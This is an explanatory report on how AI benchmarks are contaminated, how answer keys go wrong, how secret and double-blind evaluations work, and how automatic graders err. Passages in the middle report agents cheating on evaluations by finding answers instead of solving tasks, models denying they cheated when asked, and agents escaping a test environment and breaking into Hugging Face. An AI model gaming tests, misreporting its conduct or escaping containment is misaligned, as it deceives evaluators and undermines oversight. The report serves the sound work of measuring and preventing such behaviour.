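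| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All the gains are statistically clear, across 2,048 groups of items and 589,824 answers, but they are modest given that the extra training repeated each entry 32 times in each of two formats. Even the largest gain matches what a model would achieve by recalling one answer in seven and guessing the rest. However, Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength, between 28% and 44%, so the sizes of the gains partly reflect the study's design, and subtracting them from other benchmarks' scores would be a mistake.

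Rewording had different effects in the two experiments because the leaked material was different. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution, and rewording the question stopped them from doing so. Singh's models needed only one short fact, which stays true however the question is phrased. An evaluator who rewords a benchmark to remove contamination will therefore have more success with long solutions than with multiple-choice letters. Changing the correct answer would work against both.

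### Leaks in released models

The experiments above leaked answers on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for existing leaks in four public *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers, and one reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original.

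Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval (164 programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. A model built on a contaminated base model may also be contaminated without its developers knowing.

To show how much leaks might have raised a score, the researchers marked every leaked item wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

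These figures overstate the damage, because a model could have solved many of the leaked items anyway. In the example with a true accuracy of 60% and a 20% leak, the Anti-Hack score would be 48%, which is further from the truth than the inflated 68%. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.7 because only six of the 164 problems hadn't leaked, and it solved all six. On GSM8K, the published figures imply about 86% accuracy on the items not known to have leaked and 92% on the rest. If the two groups are equally hard, the leak raised the total score by about five points, but the Anti-Hack score is 74 points below that total.

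The true effect may still be larger than five points, because the matching rule is strict and may have missed leaks among the supposedly clean items. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with more tests, yet by this rule ERNIE leaked only 6% of it, presumably because the reference solutions differ.

The same researchers also found signs of leaked grading rules in a finished agent. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Its hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the ranges aren't in the instructions. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four ranges. It stated such hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A single case is weak evidence, because a model could guess some of these rules and an AI judge counted the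 cases. But guessing doesn't easily explain the difference between the two models.

### How evaluators detect contamination

The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. Outsiders can rarely do this because most developers don't release the data. Developers can search it themselves, but searches for exact strings miss paraphrases.

Researchers who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to words can also check whether the test items are suspiciously predictable to it, although a commonly worded question is predictable to any model. A more rigorous test compares the published order of the items with random shuffles. A model that has never seen the benchmark file should assign about the same probability to either. If it assigns a higher probability to the published order, the tester can calculate how unlikely that difference would be by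 chance. The method only works if the model learned the items in that order.

A tester who can see only a model's answers can check for leaked questions by giving it half a question and seeing whether it supplies the other half. The tester can also ask the same question many times. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, found that a contaminated model's answers to leaked questions kept converging on a single text, while its answers to other questions varied.

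The dates of test problems also provide evidence of leaks. Truong and colleagues recall a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, and recent problems may be harder, but a gap that wide is difficult to explain without some memorisation.

All these methods can miss a leak, especially after a base model has been trained to be an assistant, because that training can hide signs of memorisation. They also show at most that the model saw an item. Singh points out that even when a model recites a problem word for word, we can't tell whether it could have solved the problem on its own.

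Some researchers try to correct inflated scores by suppressing memorised answers while the model writes. They usually judge success by comparing the corrected model's average score with that of a clean model, one that has not seen the answers. Hou and colleagues show that this is unreliable because errors on different questions can cancel out. If a correction leaves the chance of success 10 points too high on half the questions and 10 points too low on the other half, the averages match even though the chance is wrong on every question. When they measured the gap question by question, they found that earlier methods restored much less of the clean model's performance than their developers had believed.

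### Answers found during the test

Keeping answers out of the training data doesn't protect a benchmark if the agent can find them while it works. NIST describes this as a form of an old problem, in which AI systems exploit loopholes in the tasks people give them. An agent sometimes finds an existing answer instead of solving the task, or produces something that passes only because the grader is faulty.

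Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured cheating for the security company Dreadnode by running 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and auditing the record of every attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% legitimately, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated at least once. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating, with NIST reporting it in 0.3% of its logs.

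The baseline instructions didn't forbid finding a ready-made answer, so some of this broke no stated rule. When Kouremetis added a strict prohibition with a threat of automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most of them didn't admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore can't just ask a model whether it cheated instead of doing an audit.

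The legitimate rate, 26.1%, is a lower bound on the model's ability. An agent that has found the answer can submit it without solving the task, so the attempt doesn't show whether the agent could have solved it. To support a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, an evaluator would have to run the cheated tasks again with the answers out of reach.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

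More recent figures vary widely between models. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (TechRadar, 6 December), Cawley (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security startup Gray Swan. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. InternetUA gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

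This comparison between models doesn't establish that cheating is declining over time. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of only 8.0%, but the two Gemini models may differ in more than age. An evaluator also can't assume that the low rates apply to a hacking benchmark, where the tasks themselves reward breaking into systems that someone has tried to secure.

### Marker strings and private answers

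The easiest defence is for a benchmark's builders to put a long random identifier, often called a canary string, in every file. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks from 2022, made the practice widely known. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on at least one marked file. This defence depends on developers' cooperation, and it doesn't protect a question that someone copies into a forum post without the string.

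Builders can also publish the questions and keep the answers secret, as Kaggle does during a contest. This stops the key from entering the training data by accident. But a developer can still have people solve the questions, and each published score reveals a little about the key, as the coin-tossing attack showed.

Keeping the questions private as well as the answers protects against copying and outside discussion. Gray Swan does this with its own benchmarks. But an evaluator who sends private questions to a closed model through an API still reveals them to the model's developer. Private benchmarks also become too easy for the best models about as fast as public ones.

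### New questions, sealed answers and future events

A question written after the model finished training can't be in the training data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks named in Singh's review, collect recent questions and programming problems for this reason and update them regularly. The protection is temporary because, as Hou and colleagues point out, new items can leak as soon as their builders release them. Evaluators must keep paying for replacements, and each new batch may be harder or easier than the last, which makes scores from different months difficult to compare.

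A program can produce new items more cheaply, for example by changing the numbers in the firm's multiplication question or rewriting code to look different but do the same thing. A memorised answer is useless if the numbers have changed, but practice on the same template still helps. Templates also only suit tasks whose answers a program can work out.

Research questions may take an expert weeks each to write, and the builder can keep their answers secret until a fixed date. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research and whose solutions they had not published. They posted the questions with encrypted answers and released the means to decrypt them about a week later. During that week no model could look the answers up, and the encrypted file committed the mathematicians to the answers they had written.

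Such a test can be used only once. Ten questions also give a very imprecise measure. By Hoeffding's formula, the margin of error would be 43 percentage points even if the questions were a random sample of research mathematics, which they were not. And even when an answer is sealed, someone else may have already published a similar one.

Nobody can leak the answer to a question about the future. Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses such questions in FutureEval, which compared AI forecasters with professional ones in summer 2026. The evaluator collects probabilities for events that haven't happened yet and grades them once the outcomes are known. During the test, the answer key can't be in the training data, and it isn't available to the developer, the model or even the evaluator. However, the evaluator has to wait for a score, and many outcomes depend on the same few events, so a hundred questions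 may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. A model with internet access can also copy other people's forecasts. The main limitation is that the method tests only forecasting, not other skills such as writing database queries.

### Tests run by an outside body

In a *sequestered test*, an outside body runs the model on data that the developer never receives. NIST has done this for years with face recognition. In its 2006 vendor test, companies submitted their algorithms and NIST ran them in the same environment on withheld images. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often keeps the images secret after the test but publishes the protocols, error rates and analyses of how accuracy differs between groups of people.

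NIST (2026) is now extending the method with the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. Data providers contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. Participation is voluntary. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists three initial image-analysis tasks, from quantum science, genomics and public safety, with testing from August 2026. The programme started with results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

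Sequestering keeps the test data from developers, but a public leaderboard still gives them feedback, so NIST will have to limit repeated submissions or replace its data from time to time. Sequestering also requires developers to hand over their systems. Makers of face recognition software accept this, but makers of the most capable language models rarely let the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, leave their own infrastructure, because anyone who copies the weights has the product.

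### The double-blind pilot

Until August 2026, either the evaluator had to hand over the test or the developer had to hand over the weights, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). A pilot that Google announced that month tried to avoid this choice by having both sides send their secrets to a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory. Even the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside.

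The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested it on prompts that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had held in reserve and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps.

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
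2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, and no other special power.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of all the software running in it. If the fingerprint matches the expected one, the party knows which software will handle its data.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties first exchange dummy versions of the model or the benchmark.
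5. Each party uploads its real material to the enclave, blacking out any part of its code that it wants to keep secret.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A tool checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the recipients they agreed on.

In a 2026 pilot, the evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinates the exchange. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset), so the 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides risked exposing confidential material.

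The test fell short of the full procedure in a few places. Google couldn't rewrite all of the model's code with openly available components in time, so some of it was not checked in step 6, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild every part of the enclave's system software to confirm its fingerprint. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprints. Evaluators therefore still have to trust Google to some extent not to look at their prompts, although doing so would now require deliberate tampering rather than just reading a log.

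The largest models are a further difficulty because they don't fit on one chip and would need many connected enclaves. Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computing overhead at less than 5% and regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Even a perfect enclave would protect only test items that were already secret.

### Trusting the owner of a secret test

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for others to check, so they have to rely more on what its owner tells them. A dispute over FrontierMath showed this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the benchmark from original problems by professional mathematicians and kept most of the problems private to prevent contamination. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access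 to most of the problems and solutions, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

Epoch AI replied that it should have been more open, but that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that it was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the results.

The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and a verbal agreement may well have been enough to prevent it, but outsiders had no way to tell. Even without training on the answers, a developer who can grade its own models on a test can choose the version that scores best, and the 27 variants on Chatbot Arena illustrate the effect. The separate set was the more useful part of Epoch AI's reply, since a model that does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on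 the separate set has probably benefited from that access. The separate set has to be large, though, because with 50 problems the margin of error is 19 points and only a very large difference would stand out.

Truong and colleagues propose dividing a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules for marking and combining scores, all of which they would keep private and renew. They would publish the whole design, which sets out the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, whose owner protects the questions but publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

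The proposal would help with conflicts of interest only if the published design also includes who pays for the test and who can see it. Truong and colleagues raise this problem about Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to developers. Its customers' models might do well because the training data resembles the test, even if no one leaked an item.

Supporters of full openness argue that hiding any part of a test favours those with privileged access, and they would counter contamination by constantly adding new items. Others would keep everything secret, since models can memorise whatever evaluators publish. For decisions about release, a partly hidden test is more convincing than a fully open or fully secret one, because a government needs to know what the test measures and that the developer hasn't trained on it.

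Under the hybrid, outsiders still cannot check the key. Readers of a published benchmark can find and report errors in its key, but errors in a private key may cause correct answers to be marked wrong for years. Independent auditors with access to the items could catch such errors, and so could the public if the owner released old items after replacing them.

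## What makes an answer key correct

FrontierMath, the mostly private benchmark at the centre of the funding dispute, also had a faulty answer key, even though professional mathematicians wrote its problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be safe. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a 2026 audit then corrected errors in 42% of the problems, about four times that cautious assumption. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, so models had probably been losing marks for correct answers.

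### Three standards of correctness

The key for 347 × 286 is correct if it follows from the rules of arithmetic, which anyone with a calculator can check. The same standard applies to keys for questions about theorems and the outputs of programs. People still get such keys wrong, but a careful checker can determine whether they are right. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes a logic question that has a key that lists $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as right and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

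Other keys record an expert's judgement, such as the most likely diagnosis for a set of symptoms. Nobody can compute the answer, so the practical standard is whether qualified people working independently reach the same one. Their agreement is evidence that the answer is correct but doesn't guarantee it, because experts who learned from the same textbook may share its mistakes and a lone dissenter is sometimes right.

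A key can also record a fact that changes, so it is correct only for a certain time and place. MMLU's law and accounting questions assume American rules without stating this, and those rules may change. Gema and colleagues found that two reputable sources conflict on another question, about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013. A question writer can prevent most of these problems by including the date, country and source in the question.

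### How experts build a hard question set

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how GPQA's builders tested them. Other experts, who had or were working towards a PhD in the field, got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing would give 25%. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Their remaining disagreements with the answer key could be due to bad questions or further mistakes by the experts.

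Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong. Requiring both experts to agree with the question's writer removes most incorrect keys, because two people guessing among four options would both match a wrong key only 1 time in 16. A wrong key could still pass if the writer and both experts shared the same misconception.

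Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used a different filter. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees and the organisers then selected the 2,500 public questions and kept others private.

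The reviewers checked whether questions were precise and hard enough. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post about a later audit, the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

This was risky because a filter for questions that models fail also collects questions with wrong keys. If the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly disagrees with it, and the filter counts this as a failure. Let $w$ be the share of wrong keys before filtering and $f$ the chance that the models fail a sound question. If every question with a wrong key passes the filter, the share of wrong keys afterwards is

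$$w' = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)f}$$

Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and that 3% had wrong keys. All 2,100 questions with wrong keys would be among the 13,000 that got through, so the error rate would rise from 3% to 16%. The 3% is invented, and contributors probably tried some questions more than once, but the filter would still raise the error rate. The filter also gets worse as models improve. If the models failed only 5% of sound questions, the error rate would rise from 3% to 38%.

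GPQA's requirement that outsiders fail has the same side effect, but the experts' agreement offsets it. HLE had no comparable check on every question, because having an expert solve each one would have cost far more than running a model.

### What the audits found

The audit of MMLU by Gema and colleagues is the standard older example. Fourteen people re-examined 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, tracing them to their original sources where they could. They found errors in more than 9% of this sample. Because the subjects vary in size, their estimate for MMLU as a whole was lower, at 6.49%. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors. Some errors came from faulty copying. In one chemistry question, part of the question had become option A and the original option D was missing. The error rates also count unclear questions and questions with no right answer or more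 than one, so the share of keys that are simply wrong is lower.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with one of its agents and independent experts. It reported that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 points). Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that, in the same audit, the literature supported about half the answers and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

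One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and its key was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson and predict that it would be a solid. Another key allowed an hour to use an opened single-dose ampule of medicine, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read the pharmacy standard as requiring immediate use. AI research tools often gave the one-hour answer too, possibly because of a misleading slide online, so a model could be marked correct for repeating the mistake.

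HLE's builders replied with a review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, using several reviewers per question and giving the question writers a chance to respond. Experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of the questions. Counting every question with even one dissenter raised this to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The builders also noted that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work and may not appear in the literature. That is a fair objection to an audit based on published papers, but it also means outsiders can't check those keys.

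Students from leading American universities solved a sample of 200 questions in full, and the organisers discussed disputed questions with the people who wrote them. From this sample, the organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. Given the sample size, that figure could be off by about five percentage points either way.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some corrections concerned only notation or gaps in the worked solution, so these figures don't show that nearly three-quarters of the keys were wrong. Among the questions not approved at first, the team judged 37%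 of the mathematics answers to be wrong, but could not determine whether most of the engineering and humanities answers were right.

The seven models with published results scored 7.8 to 11.5 points higher on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of this gain may be circular, because the experts used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to correct. The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes one of the seven models, though that model gained no more than the others.

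Other researchers have tried to find bad keys from models' answers alone. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. On a sound item, stronger models should match the key more often. Land and Bikel described the chance of a match with the curve

$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

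where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty and $a$ the steepness of the curve. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so $c$ is the rate at which very weak models match the key and $d$ the rate for very strong ones. They fitted each item once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If $d = 0$ explained the answers better, stronger models were moving away from the key, and they flagged the item.

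Of the 874 items flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. These rates rely on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which based them on assessments by several strong models. If the strongest models make the same mistake, the method could flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 could confirm the error. Land and Bikel also traced some errors to older benchmarks, including GSM8K, whose mistakes later builders had copied along with the questions.

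The error rate among flagged questions is a poor estimate of the error rate across a whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity questions and flagged those where at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. An AI model with access to authoritative sources then found the key wrong in 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked. The rate among unflagged questions is probably much lower, so the paper does not extend the figure to the full benchmarks.

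Benchmarks for agents are harder to audit. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that their correctness depends on the instructions, reference program, grading code and computer environment working together.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Let $w$ now be the share of wrong keys in the finished benchmark, $p$ a model's true accuracy on the sound items, and $r$ the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as a bad key. Its expected score is

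$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,p + w\,r$$

If 6% of the keys are wrong, a model that is always right has $p = 1$ and $r = 0$, so it scores 94%. A model that scores 97% on the same benchmark must match at least half of the wrong keys. The table shows four invented models on this benchmark.

| Model | True accuracy | Wrong keys matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | none | 37.6% |
| B | 30% | half | 31.2% |
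| C | 99% | none | 93.1% |
| D | 96% | half | 93.2% |

Matching half the wrong keys adds three points to both B's and D's scores. B stays well behind A, but D overtakes C even though D is the worse model. The errors are no larger near the top, but the differences in ability are smaller. Two models with true accuracies above 95% are less than five points apart, so a few wrong keys can change which one scores higher.

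The corrected HLE is an example from the lower end of the scale, as the seven models originally scored between about 20% and 40%. Their order stayed the same after the corrections, except that two tied models separated. But if the corrections were right, the original scores were about eight to twelve points too low, which matters to anyone who uses a low score as evidence that models can't yet do expert work.

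Top scores on GPQA Diamond are now close to the ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16 of 198, may be invalid, according to LabIndex, a site that tracks models. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranking with 96.3%, or about 191 questions. Even if it answered all 182 sound questions correctly, it must also have matched the key on nine of the 16 doubtful ones, which random guessing would do less than 1% of the time. The score alone doesn't show whether the 8% estimate is too high, the model worked out what the writers meant despite flaws in the questions, or it saw the answers in training.

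Agreement with keys known to be wrong can therefore reveal contamination. Land and Bikel found that one *reward model*, a model trained to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them. Gema and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in MMLU's law and logic questions, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

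### When nobody knows the answer

Someone normally has to solve a problem before its answer key can be written, so keys usually can't be used to test models on problems that no human has solved. But some solutions are much easier to check than to find, and for these a program that checks proposed solutions, called a *verifier*, can replace the key.

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's benchmark of 50 unsolved questions, each with a custom program that checks proposed answers. One of the questions involved a Hadamard matrix, a square grid filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Until 2026, nobody knew whether one with 668 rows existed. There are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill a grid of that size, too many to try, but an ordinary computer can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

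Many other problems call for a proof rather than an object. A mathematician or a model can write the proof in a language called Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If the check succeeds, the proof is correct, however long or strange it is. People still have to make sure that the formal statement of the problem means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy or false one.

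*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to grade 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model can either prove or disprove each conjecture, so the answer doesn't have to be known in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Solving even two problems that had defeated mathematicians is strong evidence of ability, much stronger than the evidence of inability from failing the other 66 on a limited budget.

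AI solved several open problems in 2026. In March, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used AI to settle a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes this as the benchmark's first AI solution. By July, AI had also made a significant contribution to the unit distance problem, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). In August, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution to the Hadamard problem by three people and the company's model Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally credited the AI.

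Verifiers can't show how much of a solution came from an AI. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page records that Huang and colleagues solved another August problem, about an algebraic structure called the Mathieu group $M_{23}$, with so much AI help that one of them thought it practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was essential but didn't work alone. Anyone using such a result as evidence of what a model can do by itself needs a record of how people guided it.

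Verifiers can also be faulty. In July Epoch AI removed two problems, one about surfaces and one about knots, because their verifiers would have missed too many correct solutions. It later removed a third because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. To guard against verifiers accepting wrong solutions, Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

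A sound verifier needs much less secrecy than an answer key, because the only way to pass is to find a real solution. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers, and OpenAI, the only buyer so far, can check as many attempts as it likes. This feedback doesn't inflate a score the way repeated submissions to a hidden key do. Once someone publishes a solution, though, later models can copy it.

No program can fully check most professional work. A business letter can contain every required fact and still offend the customer. A laboratory procedure may look right but fail when someone carries it out, and a diagnosis may stay uncertain even after treatment. Even in mathematics, Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to decide how important a problem is. For work like this, the answer key has to record expert judgement. The benchmark's builders should have several experts answer each question independently,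 and should publish how often the experts disagree.

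## How answers are graded automatically

A correct key is useful only if the grader can tell whether an answer agrees with it. The key for the firm's printer question is 20, and a model might reply "20", "twenty", "a third of an hour" or "20 minutes if the paper doesn't jam". A person can see that all four are right, but that judgement is hard to automate. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models that evaluators want to test.

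Evaluators can restrict answers to a form that a simple rule can mark. Otherwise, they have to use a model or pay people to do the marking.

### Matching letters, words and numbers

The simplest grader looks for a letter or phrase in the reply and compares it with the key. If a model writes "A is too early, so the answer is B", for example, a grader that takes the first standalone capital letter will record A. To prevent such errors, evaluators usually ask for the final answer in a fixed form or restrict the model's output to one of the allowed letters.

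Some graders ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options. This suits base models, which may not follow an instruction to choose a letter. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis. The model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.10. It gives "carbon" 0.15 and then "dioxide" 0.60, so "carbon dioxide" gets 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09, and the grader records oxygen as the model's answer. But longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more words. If the evaluator corrects for length by taking the geometric mean per word, carbon dioxide gets 0.30 and becomes the recorded answer.

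The evaluator can also list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities the model gives to their letters. Biderman and colleagues tried both approaches on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% without the options listed and 81.3% with them, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. Many companies' APIs don't return these probabilities, so an outside evaluator of a closed model often has to grade the written reply.

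For numbers, a grader can convert the answer and the key to the same form, so that 1/2 matches 0.5, and accept small differences. The tolerance has to suit the task. A margin of 1% may be reasonable for a physics measurement, but it would accept a wrong answer of 99142 for 347 × 286. For formulas, a computer algebra program can subtract the key from the answer and check that the difference simplifies to zero, so that 2(x + 1) matches 2x + 2. But if the task was to factorise x² + 2x + 1, this check would also accept the original expression copied from the question.

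### Running the answer or inspecting the result

When a grader runs a program on hidden tests, as in the firm's item 5, passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. If the firm had tested only `[3, 1, 2]` and `[8, 2, 6, 1]`, the faulty function would have earned full marks.

Some tasks require an agent to change data on a computer instead of writing an answer. Suppose an agent has to cancel one order in a shop's database and refund the customer. The grader ignores the agent's account of what it did and checks the database for a cancelled order and a refund of the right amount. It should also check that the other orders are unchanged, because an agent that refunded the customer but cancelled every order in the shop would pass the first two checks. Requiring the database to match a prepared copy exactly would be too strict, because it would fail an agent that did the task correctly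 but also added a harmless note.

### AI graders

None of these methods can mark a letter or an explanation. Older measures for longer texts, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. This count can be a very poor guide to meaning. If the reference is "The bridge is safe", the answer "The bridge is not safe" contains every word of it, while "The crossing can bear the load", which is much closer in meaning, shares only "the".

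Evaluators now often have another language model grade the answer against a reference answer or a list of criteria called a *rubric*. For a letter about an unpaid invoice, the criteria might be that it states the amount owed, sets a payment date and doesn't threaten legal action. The grading model checks whether the letter meets each criterion, and a script adds up the points. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes how HealthBench grades medical conversations this way, using criteria written by physicians.

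An AI grader can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the answer key, but it may misread an answer or accept a wrong one because it is fluently written. A grader that performs poorly in the subject may also fail to recognise an unusual correct answer.

### What a grader's mistakes do to a score

Any grader can make two kinds of mistake: failing a correct answer and passing a wrong one. Let $p$ be the true rate of correct answers, $a$ the share of correct answers that the grader passes and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. The expected pass rate is

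$$\text{observed pass rate} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The table shows the result for a grader that passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| True rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 67% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 7% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 1% |

When the true rate of correct answers is 60%, the grader's two kinds of mistake almost cancel out, so it looks excellent. When the true rate is 5%, the grader nearly triples the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such a grader inflates scores below a certain true rate and lowers scores above it. For this grader, that rate is 67%.
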